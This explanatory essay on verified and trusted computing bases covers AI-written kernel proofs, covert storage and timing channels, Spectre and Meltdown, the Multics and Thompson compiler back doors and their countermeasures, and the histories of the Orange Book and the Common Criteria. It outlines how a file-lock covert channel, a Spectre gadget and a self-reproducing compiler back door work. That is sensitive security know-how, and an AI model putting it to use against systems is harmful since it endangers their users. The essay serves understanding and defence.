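Late in the project, the researchers also found that their theorem about crash recovery did not establish that the system could recover, because it assumed that the machine restarted with a brand-new disk instead of the disk as the crash had left it. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but they had not read that far. The proof checker had accepted the proof because it was a valid proof of the wrong statement.

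Neumann's worry that systems change faster than anyone can verify them looks weaker after this project. The researchers updated the proof 26 times, each time for a new version of xv6. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. His other objection still stands, because making proofs easier to produce does not correct a wrong specification.

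### Proofs about other systems software

AI agents have also reduced the work of moving existing proofs from one language to another. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), one author directed agents that converted CompCert, a verified C compiler, from the proof language Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years, but the agents had the great advantage of starting with a finished design and complete proofs.

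Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that got its specifications from existing tests. Claude, the company's AI model, worked on 123 open-source libraries that developers already tested by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Claude proved that the compiled program would not crash on any input, whereas fuzzing tries only some. According to Smith (*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

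Proving that a library won't crash requires little new specification from people, but the property is modest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a RISC-V machine running Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a library could still return the wrong answer.

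To verify stronger properties, people have to spend more time on the specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal, down to the machine code. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance.

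*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in a language designed for verification. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions, but some defects remained. One encoder worked correctly for only one of its permitted settings, and a function that derived keys had two things swapped. Both passed every proof because nobody had specified the relevant property. Such defects came to light only through known test cases, trials with other software, and people reading the specifications.

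## What can still go wrong when the trusted part meets its specification?

A trusted base that meets its specification can still fail its users. Information may escape by a route the policy does not cover, the tools that build the base may add something not in its source code, or the policy may allow what its owners wanted to prevent.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, such as a taxpayer using a program that works out what he owes. The system can keep the program away from his other files, but the program needs to see his income and might pass the figure to its owner. If it miscalculated the tax, he would have the wrong answer as evidence, but he would probably never find out about a leak. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

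The program could save the income in a file its owner can read, or send the owner a message. An access policy can block both. But the owner also gets a copy of the bill for the service, and the program could charge $41.07 instead of $41.00 to signal a 7. Lampson thought restricting the form of bills could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

A program that never calls another program cannot leak anything, but it also cannot read a disk, so Lampson let a confined program call others that were also confined or that the customer trusted. The customer has to trust the operating system, and Lampson found that an operating system can enforce every access rule and still carry secrets from one program to another.

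### Sending bits through a file lock

His example used the file lock that keeps one program from writing to a file while another reads it, the same mechanism that fails the noninterference test. Suppose a Trojan horse is running for the major at Secret, and an accomplice program is running for the clerk at Unclassified. They agree on three Unclassified files, called data, sendclock and receiveclock, whose contents don't matter. Each program can hold a file open, and the other can detect this by trying to open it. To send one bit:

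1. The Trojan horse opens the data file if the bit is 1 and leaves it closed if the bit is 0. It then opens sendclock to signal that the bit is ready.
2. The clerk's program has been testing sendclock and now finds it locked. It tests the data file, records a 1 or a 0, and opens receiveclock to signal that it has the bit.
3. The Trojan horse finds receiveclock locked and closes sendclock.
4. The clerk's program finds sendclock free and closes receiveclock.
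5. The Trojan horse finds receiveclock free and starts on the next bit.

The clerk's program needs the two clock files to distinguish a single long 1 from two 1s in a row. The Trojan horse only reads Unclassified files and the clerk's program only writes to them, so neither breaks the read or write rule.

Lampson proposed giving the confined program its own copy of a file whenever someone else wants to write to the original. The clerk's program can then always write to the original, so its attempts reveal nothing. It is harder to find everything in a large system that one program can change and another can observe.

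### Signals in time

The lock is a storage channel, because the system stores the signal as the state of a file. Lampson reserved the word "covert" for effects such as the load on the system, but the Orange Book used it for both storage and timing channels. In MacKenzie and Pottinger's example of a timing channel, a secret program keeps the processor busy until a chosen time, and a public program checks the clock when it gets to run.

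Other users' programs disturb these timings, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get the message through anyway. Suppose the secret program sends 100 signals a second and the public program misreads 10 percent of them at random. Information theory gives the most that each signal can reliably carry, where p is the error rate:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = 1 − 0.332 − 0.137 ≈ 0.53 bits

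The noise reduces the channel's capacity from 100 bits a second to about 53. The capacity falls to zero only when p reaches one half, because the receiver can then do no better than guess.

An operating system could hide the signal by slowing programs down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson called this simple in concept but possibly demanding of resources, and suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative. Lipner was more pessimistic in his 1975 reply. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing such channels would reduce performance unreasonably and might be impossible while programs share hardware. One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, but its user could still measure time with an ordinary clock.

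A designer can also fix each program's share of the machine in advance. In *The Trusted Computing Exemplar Project*, Irvine, Levin and colleagues (2004) planned a small separation kernel that would run a set number of programs in turns of predetermined length. If a program with a 10-millisecond turn finishes after 2, such a kernel must leave the processor idle for the other 8, because the next program could infer from an early start that the previous one had finished early. This suits a device with a few known jobs much better than a busy shared computer. Irvine and colleagues noted that earlier kernel projects had struggled to redesign their systems around covert channels after building them.

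### How fast a leak is acceptable

The Orange Book accepted that some channels would remain. In section 8, it called a channel "high" if it could carry more than 100 bits a second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It considered channels below 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings. It said the base should, where possible, be able to log the use of any channel that could exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that administrators could notice a leak and respond.

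These rates have very different consequences for a document and for an encryption key. A modern key is often 256 bits long, while a one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits:

| Rate | 256-bit key | One-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | 2.56 seconds | about 22 hours |
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | about 93 days |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | about 43 minutes | about 2.5 years |

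The guideline gives large files useful protection but does little for a key, and anyone who obtains the key can decrypt all the data it protects.

An essay at Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, argues that it is inconsistent to forbid programs from passing data to a lower classification level through files while tolerating it through timing. The essay proposes that people instead certify that application programs contain no Trojan horses. But a file write could move a whole megabyte at once, so blocking it helps even if a slow timing channel stays open. Certifying every application would also bring back the work a small kernel was supposed to avoid.

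### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that use timing channels inside the processor. Both exploit speculative execution, in which a processor waiting for data from memory predicts what the program will do next and starts doing it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but does not undo changes to its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

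Consider a kernel routine that takes a number x from a user's program:

if x < length, then read B[A[x] × 4096]

The check ensures that x refers to an entry in array A. In a Spectre attack, the user's program first supplies many valid values of x, which trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed. The program then supplies an x far beyond the end of A, chosen so that A[x] is a secret byte. Suppose that byte is 75. While the processor waits for the value of length, it predicts that the check will succeed, reads the 75, and loads B[75 × 4096] into the cache. When the check fails, the processor discards the results.

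If the attacker can also read array B, he times a read from each of the 256 places that the secret byte could have selected. The read from place 75 is much faster than the others because its data is already in the cache. Lampson's channels needed a Trojan horse to send the message, but here correct code leaks it as a side effect. A proof that the routine returns the right results would still be valid.

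Meltdown broke the memory protection that separates user programs from the kernel. When a user program tried to read a kernel page, the affected processors, most of them made by Intel, blocked the access, but not before the next few instructions could use the value and leave a trace in the cache.

Operating systems stopped Meltdown by removing most of the kernel's pages from the page table while user programs run, and later processors fixed the fault in hardware. Spectre has been harder to eliminate because processors depend on guessing for much of their speed. Programmers add instructions that make the processor wait at vulnerable checks, and processors separate or erase the records they base their guesses on when they switch between programs.

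Researchers at ETH Zurich found gaps in these defences twice in 2025. In May they described Branch Privilege Injection, which read protected memory on recent Intel processors at over 5,000 bytes (40,000 bits) a second, more than 400 times the Orange Book's threshold for a "high" channel. Intel issued a fix that slowed one tested processor by up to 2.7 percent. In September the researchers described VMScape, in which a customer's virtual machine read data from the software managing it at 32 bytes a second, fast enough to read a 256-bit key in one second once the attacker had located it. Linux developers changed the system to erase the processor's records of past guesses before the managing software runs.

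The kernel proofs of 2026 do not rule out leaks through timing. The official RISC-V model that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used for xv6 defines what each instruction computes, but not how long it takes or what it leaves in a cache. The seL4 confidentiality theorem does not cover these timing effects either. Kernel developers still rely on defences against particular attacks, which they have to revise when researchers find a new attack.

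### A trap door in Multics

Spectre exploits a system that its builders made in good faith. Irvine and colleagues distinguish such outside attacks from subversion, in which someone plants hidden code in the trusted part itself. Karger and Schell, two Air Force officers, demonstrated subversion on Multics, which was then among the most secure commercial systems. Their *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) describes how they broke into the Multics computer at MIT and altered a routine in its most privileged code. The routine normally checked the name of a device. After their change, it also checked for a secret 72-bit password next to its usual input, and anyone who supplied the password could read or change any word in the privileged part of the system.

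A random input had one chance in 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, of setting off the trap door, so ordinary tests would not reveal it. The officers changed only the object code, so the trap door did not appear in the source code. They also reset the date on the altered files. The trap door took them about 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time.

Honeywell removed that trap door after the officers briefed the company. Karger and Schell (2002) recount in *Thirty Years Later* that they had planted another in the software for the next Multics machine, which Honeywell shipped to the Pentagon. They had made it harmless, but changing one instruction would have activated it. Their 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when an audit at General Motors turned up a strange error code.

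A customer could remove a trap door in the object code by recompiling the system from clean source. Karger and Schell saw that an attacker could prevent this by altering the compiler. The altered compiler would insert the trap door whenever it compiled the privileged part of Multics, and would insert the same alteration whenever it compiled a new version of the compiler.

### Thompson's compiler

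Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler and described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The lecture starts from the fact that a compiler can contain information that is missing from its source. Suppose a programmer wants the C compiler, which is itself written in C, to recognise "\v" as the vertical tab character. The old compiler doesn't recognise the symbol, so he first writes the character's number, 11, in the source and compiles it. The new compiler does recognise "\v", so he can replace the 11 with "\v" and compile again. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler inherits it.

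Thompson used the same method to hide a back door:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that it recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password.
2. He added code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes.
3. He compiled this version, installed it, and restored the original source.

From then on, the installed compiler put the back door into every login program it compiled and both changes into every new compiler. An inspector who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code, and that an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode could hide the same kind of attack.

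The attack takes little code. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reproduces Thompson's original, which was written by 1975 and consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Another group at Bell Labs installed the compiler without knowing about the back door. They noticed a problem because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

Simpler compiler attacks have reached the public. Skrimstad's thesis, which carries out a self-replicating attack on the Go compiler, cites XcodeGhost and W32/Induc. In the 2015 XcodeGhost attack, developers downloaded altered copies of Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to their iPhone apps.

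As Thompson warned, a proof about source code cannot detect his back door. The later seL4 proof and the xv6 proof can detect such a back door because they cover the compiled program. Most programs have no proof of this kind, so their users need other ways to check what a compiler produced.

### Checking the tools

The Orange Book partly addressed this through trusted distribution, an A1 requirement to check delivered software against the master copy. That check does not help if the developer's compiler was already corrupt when it made the master. A1 therefore also required developers to build new versions from source with a compiler under strict control. Karger and Schell trace this rule to their compiler trap door. The rule makes later tampering harder, but it cannot show that the compiler started out clean.

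Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a test that can. Let S be the source of a compiler, and C the suspect program that supposedly results when the compiler compiles S. The tester also needs an unrelated compiler, T:

1. Compile S with T to get C1. Its instructions will differ from C's, because T translates programs differently, but it should behave as S describes.
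2. Compile S with C1 to get C2.
3. Compare C2 with C, bit by bit.

If C is honest, C and C2 were both produced by compiling S with a compiler that behaves as S describes, so they should be identical. If C contains Thompson's back door, it has extra instructions that C2 lacks. The unrelated compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as it doesn't interfere with this test. The defender can choose it after the attack, or write one for the purpose.

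Wheeler proved the method formally in 2009 and applied it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source. People still have to read the source, because it could contain a back door.

The comparison works only if compiling the same source twice gives identical results. Compilers often prevent this by including the time, a file name or the user's name in their output. A build without such differences is called reproducible. Reproducible builds also help against a simpler attack. Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, points out that the least visible way to attack an open-source project is to replace the compiled programs and leave the source alone. If the build is reproducible, anyone can detect the replacement by rebuilding the program and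 comparing the results.

Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced in May that Debian, a large Linux distribution, would block new packages from its next release if nobody could reproduce them, along with existing packages that stopped being reproducible. There would be some exceptions. In test builds for that release, the Reproducible Builds project reproduced 36,285 of 37,679 source packages for ordinary PC processors, or 96.3 percent. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in June that two thirds of the apps in the Android collection IzzyOnDroid were reproducible.

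Matching builds don't expose Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupt compiler, because they all get the same corrupt program. Somebody also has to test the compiler against a different one. Hardware is harder to check because, as Wheeler notes, nobody has a simple way to confirm that two chips are equal.

### System Z

Even if the base has no leaks and its tools are trustworthy, the policy may be wrong. Bell and LaPadula used their Basic Security Theorem to justify proving a system secure by checking its starting state and then each operation. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary system, System Z, that passes both checks but protects nothing. Whenever anyone makes a request, it lowers every subject and object to the lowest security level and then grants the request.

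If the clerk asks to read the major's Secret mission file, System Z relabels everyone and everything as Unclassified. The clerk and the file are now at the same level, so both the read rule and the write rule hold. Every state of System Z therefore obeys both rules, and the system counts as secure under the theorem even though the clerk can read the mission file.

McLean's deeper criticism was that the theorem says very little about security. It is an instance of mathematical induction, which works for any property P:

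if the first state has P, and every step from a state with P leads to a state with P, then every reachable state has P.

This is equally true if P means "every file is Unclassified". A developer can use the theorem to help show that a system keeps to a definition of security, but not to show that the definition is a good one.

Bell and other defenders of the model replied that it assumed tranquility, meaning that nobody can change a file's level while the system is running. System Z cannot exist under that condition. The reply is fair for systems with fixed labels, but real organisations declassify documents, as the officer at the ACCAT Guard did, and a system that allows this needs further rules for who may lower a label and when. MacKenzie and Pottinger leave open whether System Z refutes the model, but the example at least shows that a developer who cites the theorem must also state how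 labels can change.

### Clark and Wilson's case for integrity

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney raised a broader objection in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about keeping secrets, and that the Orange Book's mandatory rules did not address this need.

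Clark and Wilson started from two old business practices. One is the well-formed transaction, in which staff may change records only in ways that keep the accounts consistent. A bank's books should satisfy:

yesterday's balance + deposits − withdrawals = today's balance

If an account held $500 yesterday and has since had $200 in deposits and $50 in withdrawals, today's balance must be $650. A teller who types in $6,500 breaks the equation. The other practice is separation of duty. If one employee orders goods, another confirms their arrival and a third pays the bill, none of them can fake a purchase alone.

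The access matrix cannot easily express these practices, because it pairs a subject with an object. Clark and Wilson wanted the system to check the combination of user, program and data. The teller may change account balances through the program that records deposits, but not through a text editor. The system must also stop the person who certifies a program from running it on the accounts.

Clark and Wilson drew their evidence from business practice, and MacKenzie and Pottinger's history supports it. Banks wanted protection against unauthorised changes and had no elaborate system of clearances, so the Orange Book's A and B divisions were largely irrelevant to them. But military and commercial security differed less in their techniques than in their priorities. Theodore Lee, one of the Orange Book's architects, argued in 1988 that a system could enforce much of Clark and Wilson's policy with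 mandatory labels that describe how reliable data is rather than how secret it is.

Somebody has to check that each program that changes the accounts keeps them balanced. Those programs are part of the trusted base for the bank's policy, and a kernel that perfectly enforced the read and write rules would not reduce the work of examining them.

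## What happened when real products were evaluated?

The Orange Book expected manufacturers to start with C2 and B1 ratings and soon move on to B2, B3 and A1. The first ratings came out in 1984. By the end of 1990, according to Lipner, the National Computer Security Center had completed 12 evaluations at C2, and three products held a B1 rating. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or above.

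### The record from 1984 to 1998

Lipner's figures give these totals:

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

The table counts 76 evaluations, 60 of them at C2 or B1. The number of products was smaller because vendors often submitted new versions of the same product. A few entries are databases or network components.

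Repeat evaluations also explain some of the growth in the upper classes after 1990. New versions of SCOMP went through several evaluations, and Secure Xenix went through two at B2. IBM built Secure Xenix, a version of Unix for personal computers, in the mid-1980s, but gave it to Walker's consulting company instead of continuing to sell it.

### RACF and the meaning of the criteria

RACF was an IBM product that added access controls to the company's MVS operating system. The 1982 draft of the criteria had named it as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it received a C1, a rating no other product ever got.

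The people involved remember differently why RACF, IBM's product, failed to earn a C2. Lipner found no document that explains it, but recalls that discussion at the time centered on C2's ban on leftover data in reused storage. IBM's engineers thought enforcing the ban would slow the machine too much. ACF2, a competing product, met this requirement and earned a C2 at about the same time. Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, says RACF failed because customers could turn off its audit log to gain speed. In both accounts, IBM decided that a required control would reduce performance too much.

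Both requirements were in the published text, but later disputes were about what the text meant. For example, C2 required control over access to "named objects", such as files and programs. Vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether these included the channels that running programs use to exchange messages. They also disagreed about how far the login and audit rules applied to operators in the machine room, who could handle the tapes and printed output.

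The authors had worked together for years and thought their terms were clear. Schaefer recalls that when evaluators asked them what a passage meant, they often gave different answers. The center therefore began to treat each decision as a precedent and sent it through rounds of review that took weeks, months or even years. Meanwhile, a vendor might have to choose a design without knowing whether it would qualify. The decisions also tended to add requirements, a tendency people called "criteria creep". One 1988 entry in the center's online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

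Documentation caused similar trouble. The Orange Book required little at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding detailed design documents because they could not understand the products without them. Vendors often responded by hiring people to document existing products. Daniel Faigin, in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, written for the Orange Book's thirtieth anniversary, points out that documents written after the fact do not make a product more trustworthy. They can help an evaluator find a flaw, but they come too late to guide the design.

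### Digital's VAX security kernel

The security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation developed for its VAX computers may be the costliest disappointment on record. It was a hypervisor for which Digital wanted an A1 rating. The project began in 1981, a feasibility study had favorable results in 1982, and a prototype was running by 1984. Full tests at customers' sites began in late 1989 and were highly successful, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

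The kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, a lot for code that people were supposed to analyze completely. An A1 rating required a complete formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines for this kernel, but the team never finished it. The developers believed the kernel could earn an A1, but the center never rated it.

By the time the kernel was ready for customers, the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and many organizations were replacing shared computers with individual workstations. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and potential customers complained. US export rules for B3 and A1 operating systems would probably have blocked many foreign sales, even to close NATO allies.

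Lipner, the manager responsible, concluded that Digital would lose less money by cancelling the kernel than by selling it. Digital had plans to fix the technical shortcomings, but he did not think sales would ever cover the cost of the work. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers.

### A product that did reach the market

SCOMP earned an A1 rating, but Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When the company moved the system to newer hardware, it asked its marketing staff how much larger the market would be with an A1 rating than with a B3. They estimated 5 percent at most. Honeywell stopped the formal verification work and aimed for B3.

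Low sales made each copy more expensive. If the proofs and the evaluation add $6 million to a product's cost, the company has to recover an extra $200,000 per copy if it sells 30 copies, but only $2,000 if it sells 3,000. The higher price drives away buyers, which raises the price again.

Slow evaluation made this worse. Blacker, the set of network security devices that earned an A1 in 1991, spent five years in evaluation. During such waits, competitors released newer, cheaper products without ratings. Government agencies often asked for strong security in their requests for proposals and then waived or weakened the requirement. The center created a program to extend ratings to new versions without a full reevaluation, but it covered only the lower classes. While Schaefer was there, his colleagues could not agree on how to apply it to B2 and above.

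Purchasing rules could also work against a product that had already qualified. When the Air Force tried to require a B2 system, a procurement officer refused because Multics was the only B2 system available, so the requirement would prevent competition. Other buyers demanded an A1 system where Schaefer thought a B1 would have been enough.

The systems could also be hard to use. The Naval Research Laboratory tested Bell and LaPadula's rules on military email and found the result almost unusable, although informal reports suggested that the rules worked for the analysts and programmers at the Pentagon's data center. Schaefer could not persuade the evaluation center's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any product the center had rated.

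### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The center promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92", though C2 was a much lower standard than the Orange Book was meant to encourage.

Lipner thinks the evaluation counts suggest that the policy worked. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, so a government customer could hardly avoid buying one that had gone through a C2 evaluation. But 46 of the 76 evaluations came after 1992, including 17 in 1994 alone. If the policy caused the increase, much of its effect came after the deadline.

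A rating also applied only to the configuration that the evaluators had examined. In 1996, Windows NT's C2 rating required a stand-alone machine with the floppy drives disabled, so the rating did not cover NT on an office network.

Faigin still gives the campaign some credit. Microsoft had to build stronger security into NT to meet C2, and later versions of Windows descend from NT. A commenter on his essay, who had worked in the field in the 1980s, called the evaluation process "essentially a failure" at producing usable products. But the commenter thought it had improved products throughout the industry, because engineers learned about security from the evaluators and took that knowledge to other companies.

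### Lipner's verdict and Schaefer's defense

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's harms appear to outweigh its benefits. The book made vendors more aware of security and eventually led governments to cooperate on evaluations. But researchers and vendors put years of work into what he calls blind alleys: mandatory security and its formal models, excessive documentation, and access controls that customers never used. The government did not buy enough computers to change how vendors built them, and neither the government nor commercial customers valued the changes the book required.

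Schaefer agrees that customers resisted, but he does not think this makes the seven classes a mistake. He blames the evaluation process, which drove vendors away because they could not predict how long it would take or how much it would cost. In his retrospective he also complained that hardly any commercial product matched the protection of Multics, and that so-called kernels had grown to millions of lines of privileged code.

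Both men had a personal stake. Schaefer had helped write the criteria, while Lipner had cancelled a product designed to meet them and later led Microsoft's program for developing secure software. The sales figures support Lipner's claim that few customers would accept the price, delays and inconvenience of A1 systems. Some buyers did request strong security but then settled for less. The figures cannot show whether A1 systems resisted attack better, because so few were in use.

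### The Common Criteria

The center evaluated only American products, so other countries set up their own programs. A vendor that sold both in the United States and abroad often had to pay for two evaluations. Around the end of the 1990s, the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. By 2015, Lipner counted 17 countries that carried out Common Criteria evaluations and nine more that accepted the results.

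The Common Criteria separates what a product does from the evidence that it works, as the earlier European criteria had. A protection profile lists the requirements for one type of product. The *Protection Profile for Virtualization*, for example, describes the threats hypervisors face and the conditions they can rely on. It then sets requirements for functions such as logging, encryption and user identification, and specifies the evidence the developer must supply. The vendor then writes a security target, which describes what its product does and how much of it the evaluation covers.

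The standard also defines seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators mainly test whether the product's functions match its documentation. EAL4 adds a review of the design and source code, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design. The vendor of the one-way box, which fit none of the Orange Book's classes, could claim only its single function and still seek an EAL7 rating.

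This flexibility makes the level easy to misread. Two EAL4 products may have quite different security claims, so a buyer has to read both security targets to compare them. Faigin adds that some of the Orange Book's requirements, such as protecting passwords and keeping running programs apart, are no longer explicit in the Common Criteria. He says people assume those protections are there, but he questions whether anyone tests for them.

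Private laboratories now do much of the evaluation work that the center did with government staff and contractors. In 2025 the laboratory atsec evaluated VMware's ESXi hypervisor under the US program. Broadcom, which owns ESXi, sponsored the evaluation. On the cover of the *VMware ESXi 8.0 Update 3e Assurance Activity Report*, Vandersmissen, Sikkema and Barton (2025) warn readers not to use the report to claim certification or endorsement by any federal agency.

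### The US decision of 2014

The first Common Criteria evaluations repeated many of the Orange Book's problems, including long design documents and frequent disputes over interpretation. From the late 1990s, outside researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products proved no better under attack than unevaluated ones. By 2005 some countries had begun to doubt the process, and the member countries eventually decided that the detailed examinations brought no benefit.

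In March 2014 the US program announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specified features from then on. For example, a tester might confirm that an account locks after five wrong passwords without searching the rest of the system for a way around the login.

As Lipner points out, broad evaluation of operating systems was central to the Orange Book. But the evidence against it came mostly from ordinary commercial products with large trusted bases, and vendors wrote much of the documentation for these products after building them. It is weak evidence against evaluating small systems that engineers designed for analysis from the start.

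### Europe's scheme

The European Union has kept a broader evaluation system. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, came into full use in February 2025 and replaces member states' national schemes. It is voluntary and has two levels, "substantial" and "high".

The assurance level depends on how hard the evaluators tried to find and exploit weaknesses, which the Common Criteria grades from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Grades 1 and 2 count as "substantial" and grades 3 to 5 as "high". Evaluators estimate how much time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment each attack would take, and at the top grade the product must resist attackers who have a great deal of all five. Companies must also watch for new vulnerabilities after certification, which a one-time examination would miss.

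A buyer can learn little about a certificate's conditions from the certificate itself. Mujal's 12-page report for the Dutch program (2025) has separate sections on the assumptions behind one certificate and the limits of its scope.

### Android's protected hypervisor

On 30 July 2025 the certification company TrustCB certified pKVM, the protected hypervisor in Google's Android. pKVM isolates sensitive programs, such as those that recognize fingerprints, in virtual machines whose memory even Android's main kernel cannot read. Google announced the certificate two weeks later in *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* (2025).

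The certificate follows SESIP, a European standard with five levels for evaluating the components of connected devices. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance* explains that level 1 rests on the developer's own assessment, while levels 4 and 5 require a rigorous evaluation. pKVM received level 5, which includes the attack testing of AVA_VAN.5. It is the only product at that level in TrustCB's *SESIP certificates*, a list that runs to July 2026. One chip has level 4, and most of the others have level 2 or 3. Nearly as few products have reached the top of this scale as reached the top of the Orange Book's.

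DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025) describes how the company's laboratory evaluated the hypervisor. DEKRA's staff first worked with Google to identify the main security requirements and decide what to examine. They then analyzed the hypervisor in depth and built special tools to test it. According to Google, the result shows that the hypervisor can resist skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge and access.

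Google also plans to require Android manufacturers to use isolation technology that meets the same standard for some security operations. This could create the steady demand that A1 products never had, because manufacturers that want to sell Android phones will have less freedom to choose a cheaper alternative.

The certificate has several limits:

- **Hardware:** DEKRA evaluated only software. Even if the hypervisor has no flaws, the processor in a particular phone might leak data between virtual machines, as in a Spectre attack.
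- **Other software:** the certificate covers the hypervisor, so it does not show that a fingerprint program running in a virtual machine handles its data safely.
- **Later versions:** TrustCB certified version 14-6.1. If Google changes the code, someone has to check whether the evidence still applies.
- **Undiscovered flaws:** DEKRA and Google describe analysis and attack testing, not a proof that the code is correct. Anderson's objection to tiger teams still applies, although evaluators who can read the source code and build their own tools have a much better chance of finding flaws.

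## Does a smaller trusted base mean fewer serious breaches?

Too few A1 systems went into use to show whether a small, closely examined base leads to fewer breaches. The usual argument for a small base is that programmers make mistakes at some rate, so less code means fewer mistakes. Researchers have since gathered evidence, but mostly about flaws and trial attacks rather than real break-ins.

### The argument from size

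If code has r flaws per 1,000 lines, a program of n thousand lines should have about r × n flaws. Take r = 0.5, purely as an illustration:

- a kernel of 10,000 lines: 0.5 × 10 = 5 flaws
- a kernel of 26 million lines, the size of Linux in 2018: 0.5 × 26,000 = 13,000 flaws

*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) used this rate for Linux. It was the most optimistic of several published estimates, which went up to 6 per 1,000 lines. All 26 million lines of Linux count because they all run in kernel mode.

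An attacker may need only one flaw. If flaws occur independently, the chance that the small kernel has none is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent. A small base will therefore still almost certainly contain mistakes, but people can realistically hope to find them all. Heiser (2026) points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on small, unverified kernels.

The argument also assumes a constant rate of defects per line, but real rates vary widely. Before verification, seL4's 8,700 lines of C had at least 160 defects, or about 18 per 1,000 lines, though the code had not yet been tested as a finished product would be. The rate found in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was much lower. Its maintainer reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that an Anthropic AI model searched hundreds of thousands of lines and found about twenty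 bugs and one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. That is at most about 0.1 bugs per 1,000 lines, although a single search probably missed some.

These two rates differ by a factor of about 180, while the kernels' sizes differ by a factor of 2,600. Even at seL4's early rate, the small kernel would have 180 flaws, compared with 13,000 in the large one.

A more serious objection is that moving code out of the base may only move the risk. If a designer takes the file system out of the kernel and runs it as an ordinary program, it still has the same flaws, and an application that keeps secrets in files still depends on it. The benefit of a smaller base depends on which services each application needs, and Biggs and colleagues tried to estimate that benefit.

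### Linux flaws on an imaginary microkernel

"The Jury Is In: Monolithic OS Design Is Flawed" examines all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public catalogue rated critical in late 2017. For each one, it considers what an attacker could have done if Linux's services had run as separate programs on seL4, each with only the access it needed.

The answer depends on what is under attack, so they imagined an application with no bugs of its own that used the network, file storage and a display. It protected itself where it could, for example by encrypting the data it sent. They also assumed each flaw would have the worst effect its description allowed.

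Two of the three authors judged every vulnerability independently, and the third settled any disagreements. Three vulnerabilities had too little information to classify. The other 112 came out as follows:

| Effect on the application | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the flawed service is outside the kernel | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the kernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
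| Loses a service, but its data is safe | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

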